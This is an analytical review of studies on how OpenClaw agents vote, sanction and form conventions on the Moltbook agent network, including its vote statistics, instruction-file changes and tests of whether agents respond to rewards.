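The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps a language model working in the background on its owner's computer. As Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues explain in *Form Without Function* (2026), the owner installs Moltbook as an add-on, which tells the agent to fetch a file of instructions from Moltbook's server at a set interval, which has been 30 minutes since early February 2026. The agent works through the file as a checklist, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting, then stops until the next round. It gets no payment or other reward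 for taking part. Moltbook can edit the file at any time, and agents then follow the new version.

### Many upvotes, almost no downvotes

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected posts and comments from the network's first 40 days.

| | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Number collected | 1.3 million | 6.7 million |
| Share without an upvote | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Upvotes | 3,156,630 | 851,483 |
| Downvotes | 19,340 | 1,084 |

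Downvotes make up an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of votes on Reddit, but on Moltbook they made up 0.6 per cent of votes on posts and about 0.1 per cent of votes on comments.

The correlation between a post's length in words and its upvotes was 0.063, so length accounted for about 0.4 per cent of the variation in votes. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that votes do not reflect quality. Their data don't quite establish this, because they measured length and links rather than quality, and a careful voter might well ignore length. The low correlation does suggest that the voting agents lacked the strong preference for long answers that many AI judges have.

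Harmful posts give better evidence about sanctions. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a classifier to label 2.5 million posts and comments, then identified the ten accounts that had produced the most toxic, manipulative or malicious material. Those accounts had received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. Agents did occasionally vote against something, since 165 of the downvotes went to one account whose output was almost all harmful, but it also received 5,933 upvotes.

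Karma is hard to interpret as a measure of reputation. The account with the most karma had about 235,000 points but only four posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.001 between karma and followers, whereas *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports 0.43 and treats karma as a sign of trust between agents. A few accounts with enormous karma can bring such a correlation close to zero, so the two samples may differ mainly in whether they include those accounts.

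### Six changes to the instructions

Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to compare agents' behaviour before and after six changes to their instructions or limits. These changes were natural experiments because Moltbook made them at known times and for reasons other than research.

| Date in 2026 | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day | No visible effect |
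| 5 February | Agents check in every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | Share of posts with a comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | Limits on an agent's first 24 hours | First-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0 per new agent |
| 14 February | Ban on promoting cryptocurrency in the main community | Cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83% |
| 25 February | Arithmetic puzzle before a post becomes visible; looser rules on following | Posts per day rose by 160% |
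| About 1 March | New checklist: answer replies first, don't post for the sake of it, upvote what you enjoy | Posts per day fell by 48% |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents respond to hard limits immediately and ignore general advice until it becomes a step in the checklist. This is plausible, but none of the comparisons has a control group, and two of the most striking effects probably had other causes.

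The limits of 8 February still allowed a new agent 20 comments on its first day. If actions are posts plus comments, the average number of comments per new agent fell from about 29 to 0.4, far below the limit, while the average number of posts hardly changed. A wave of new accounts that only posted would produce the same pattern, and accounts that mass-produced posts to create a digital token were flooding the network that week.

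The ban on cryptocurrency posts has a similar problem. Their share of posts in the main community fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 per cent. Together with the daily counts, this implies that other posts there also fell by nearly 80 per cent, so most of the drop in cryptocurrency posts came from a general decline in posting.

The change of about 1 March made voting an explicit step for the first time. The new file included the instruction to "upvote every post or comment you genuinely enjoy". Zerhoudi and colleagues had only four days of data after the change. In those days the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4 to 4.8 per cent, while the share of posts with one fell from 62.5 to 60.9 per cent. The rate for comments had already varied by more than 0.4 percentage points without such an instruction, since it was 2.7 per cent over the whole period. Newer comments may also have had less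 time to collect votes, which would hide part of any real effect. The figures therefore give little indication of whether the instruction worked.

Owners can also add voting to their agents' instructions. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers ran their own agents on Moltbook with a checklist that included upvoting whatever the agent found interesting. Such an agent's choice of what to upvote may reflect the model's taste, but it votes because someone put that step in the checklist.

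### Do agents move towards what earns votes?

Votes can enforce a standard only if they change what agents do next. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested whether agents' later posts became more like their better-received ones.

They divided each agent's posts, in order, into windows of, for example, ten. Within a window they took the 30 per cent of posts with the highest net scores (upvotes minus downvotes) and the 30 per cent with the lowest. A language model turned each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that posts about similar things had similar numbers. Averaging these lists gave a position for the top posts, the bottom posts, the whole window and the next window. Li and colleagues then calculated

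net progress = [d(next, bottom) − d(now, bottom)] − [d(next, top) − d(now, top)]

where d is the distance between two positions. Suppose an agent's current posts are on average 0.20 from both its top and its bottom posts. If its next ten posts are 0.15 from the top ones and 0.25 from the bottom ones, its net progress is 0.05 − (−0.05), or 0.10. A positive number means that the agent has moved towards what earned votes.

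An agent's subject matter also drifts for reasons unrelated to votes, and some of that drift will be towards its popular posts by chance. To account for this, Li and colleagues shuffled the scores among the posts in each window and repeated the calculation. Shuffling removes the information about which posts other agents liked, so any response to votes should appear as a difference between the real and shuffled results.

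The researchers found almost none. Both sets of results centred on zero and overlapped nearly completely, whether the comparison used meaning or word patterns. Agents' later posts also did not become more like the posts they had commented on.

This is the most direct test of social reward on Moltbook, but it would miss some kinds of response. An agent that began checking its facts more carefully while writing about the same subjects would show almost no change on this measure. The test also needs two full windows, or 20 posts at that setting, so it leaves out most agents. And since over half of all posts had no upvotes, the top and bottom groups must often have differed by only a vote or two, or not at all, which gives even an agent willing to learn from votes little to learn from.

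### Warnings and complaints

Other researchers have found agents objecting to one another's conduct. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) searched 39,026 posts for words that might prompt another agent to act, such as "run", "must" and "how to", and found them in 18.4 per cent. They then searched 5,712 comments for warnings such as "unsafe" or "don't do this", which they call norm enforcement. The warnings were more common under posts with words that might prompt action than under other posts.

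A keyword search can't distinguish a reprimand from a discussion of the same subject. For example, a post on how to avoid unsafe software contains instructions, and an agent that agrees with it may well use the word "unsafe". Zerhoudi and colleagues used a classifier trained on human debates, which labelled only 0.01 per cent of the relations between messages as conflict. That classifier may miss polite warnings, so the true rate of objection probably lies between the two results. Manik and Wang also did not check whether warned agents changed their behaviour.

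The token posts are a clearer case, because software can recognise them by their fixed format. In *MoltNet*, a study of the network's first month, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted nearly 600,000 of them, more than half of all posts. They looked for reactions in communities that had nothing to do with cryptocurrency and found 886 posts discussing the tokens. Of these, 305 were complaints, including one saying that every other post was token spam with "zero actual conversations". Complaints also appeared in half of the communities that discussed the tokens but had received no token posts.

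These agents evidently treated the token posts as a misuse of the network. But they made about one complaint for every 2,000 token posts, and the complaints don't seem to have stopped the spam. The sanction that worked came from the company running the site. In *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) compared two copies of the network taken a week apart and found that its operators had deleted 57,093 posts, most of them token spam.

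Chen and colleagues also describe agents mocking generic, insincere posts as the work of a "LinkedIn Molty". One widely read post complained that the network rewarded "reaction over truth, utility, or reliability". Its 728 upvotes show that agents can upvote a demand for higher standards, but not whether they then apply those standards. An agent that writes a bad post may also never learn of the criticism. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 91.4 per cent of authors whose posts drew comments never commented in the discussion themselves, and until March the checklist had no step for reading replies.

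### An apparent response to rewards

Feng and colleagues also report that agents respond strongly to upvotes, which seems to contradict Li and colleagues. For each agent, Feng and colleagues calculated the share of its posts that came after its most upvoted one. They took a share above half as a sign that the reward had made the agent more active. The share averaged about 60 per cent among agents with the most karma and about 35 per cent among those with little.

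Chance alone could produce much of this pattern. If an agent has written n posts and its most popular one falls at a random place among them, the average share that comes afterwards is

(n − 1) / 2n

That is a third for an agent with three posts and 48 per cent for one with 20. Agents with little karma tend to have written few posts, which is enough to explain their low share. The 60 per cent for agents with high karma could reflect the excitement of the launch. Chen and colleagues found that posts averaged 31.7 comments in the first 11 days and 1.7 by the middle of February. If votes dropped off in a similar way, active agents would have their most popular posts early and most of their posts afterwards, whether or not they noticed the votes.

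Feng and colleagues also found that 71 per cent of agents wrote posts that were less like their own profile descriptions after their most upvoted post than before it. But agents were drifting away from their descriptions from the first day, so comparing posts before and after almost any date might show the same thing. Shuffling the scores, as Li and colleagues did, would separate the effect of upvotes from this drift. The comparison also doesn't show whether agents moved towards what other agents liked, because it only measures how closely posts match the profiles.

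Most of the disagreement therefore disappears. Agents object to some posts, but there is no good evidence that objections or votes change what the agents who receive them write.

### Votes over eight months

Most of these studies end in February or March 2026. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers the network until 6 October, with a dataset of 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments. Downvotes were still only 0.31 per cent of votes.

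They also found that a post with ten times as many comments as another has about six times as many upvotes, whereas on Reddit it has about ten times as many. The pattern held for authors with high and low karma and for posts of every age. Upvotes therefore rise predictably with comments, but this could happen even if agents didn't care about votes, because the feed can favour posts with high scores and agents can only vote on what they see.

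Votes give some information about which communities agents will join next. Li, Han and Zhang (2026) tried to predict these communities in *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* Their best simple method found 2.4 per cent of them when it counted all past activity equally, and 5.6 per cent when it gave more weight to activity that had earned karma. Agents may have been drawn to well-received communities, or the site may have shown them more of those communities.

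### Is voting on Moltbook a norm?

Voting clearly passes the regularity test, one of Anagnou and Salge's three tests for a norm. Agents upvote a fair number of posts, mostly ignore comments and almost never downvote, and this pattern has lasted for months.

Nothing suggests that the agents maintain this pattern by reacting to one another. By any measure in these studies, an agent that downvoted freely would lose nothing. The pattern more likely comes from the checklist, which is environmental scaffolding in Anagnou and Salge's terms, and from the agreeable manner models learn in training. A proper test would hide votes and karma in some randomly chosen communities and leave the instructions unchanged. If agents there wrote and voted as before, reactions to votes could not have been maintaining the behaviour.

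Multiple equilibria are hard to test for because there is only one Moltbook. Its communities are imperfect substitutes for separate groups, since they share an instruction file, many of the same models and some of the same agents. Feng and colleagues found recurring kinds of post in 130 of 189 communities, which could mean that each of them has its own conventions or that a few automated accounts repeat themselves in each. *How Agents Represent Humans* (2026) reports no consistent difference in feedback between agents' posts in familiar communities and their posts elsewhere, although agents might do better in communities they knew well if communities rewarded different things.

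### Owners, spam and missing memories

The results may reflect how people set up the agents more than the agents themselves. De Marzo and colleagues cite a security firm's finding that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents registered at the time. Zerhoudi and colleagues found nearly 107,000 linked X accounts, almost all with a single agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. That conclusion seems too confident, because 71 per cent of those accounts had no description and only a default picture, and anyone can create such accounts in bulk. Moltbook also can't verify that an agent acted without its owner's help, so some complaints and votes may have come from people.

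Spam makes even basic counts uncertain. Feng and colleagues count 356,389 token posts for 9 February alone, while Chen and colleagues' two collections contain 57,113 posts of any kind for that day. De Marzo and colleagues found that fewer than 1 per cent of posts had attracted about half of all stored comments, mostly from bots repeating themselves. Comment votes would still be scarce if spam were excluded. Even if half of the comments in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data were spam that nobody upvoted, about 95 per cent of the rest would have had no upvote.

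Lack of memory is probably the most important limitation. OpenClaw agents usually start each session with at most some notes from earlier ones, and *The Moltbook Files* (2026) finds little evidence of lasting memory or relationships among them. Agents can't respond to scores they never see, whereas in the naming game every prompt listed the agent's recent results, and groups soon agreed. The same models might respond to votes on Moltbook if their checklist began with a summary of how their last ten posts had done.

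As far as these studies show, votes on Moltbook also don't train the models that write the posts, whereas Cursor changes its model when users reject its suggestions. Developers may train later models on posts collected from the web, but the votes might not be included. Nearly all the tests of how agents respond to one another used data from early 2026, and newer models with better memory could behave differently. The data that run to October cover votes and discussions but don't show whether authors adapt.

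### Shared conventions without votes

Agents can also come to behave alike without votes or sanctions. In June 2026, agents that kept no memory between sessions began leaving notes for one another on a small public wiki. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, found that the agents chose pages, usernames and wording roughly in proportion to how common each option was in what they could see. Individual pages became fairly consistent, but they settled on different wording from one another.

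Like Moltbook's voters, the wiki's agents shared habits. They came closer to passing the test of multiple equilibria because their habits varied from page to page. But an agent lost nothing by choosing another word, so copying is enough to explain the habits. The text on the page also served as the memory the agents lacked. Terms invented on the wiki spread almost entirely by copying, whereas agents more often kept their own way of writing numbers and capital letters, whatever the page showed. If standards of evaluation behave similarly, agents would readily pick up a new marking convention from old verdicts but would be slower to give up a preference learned in training.
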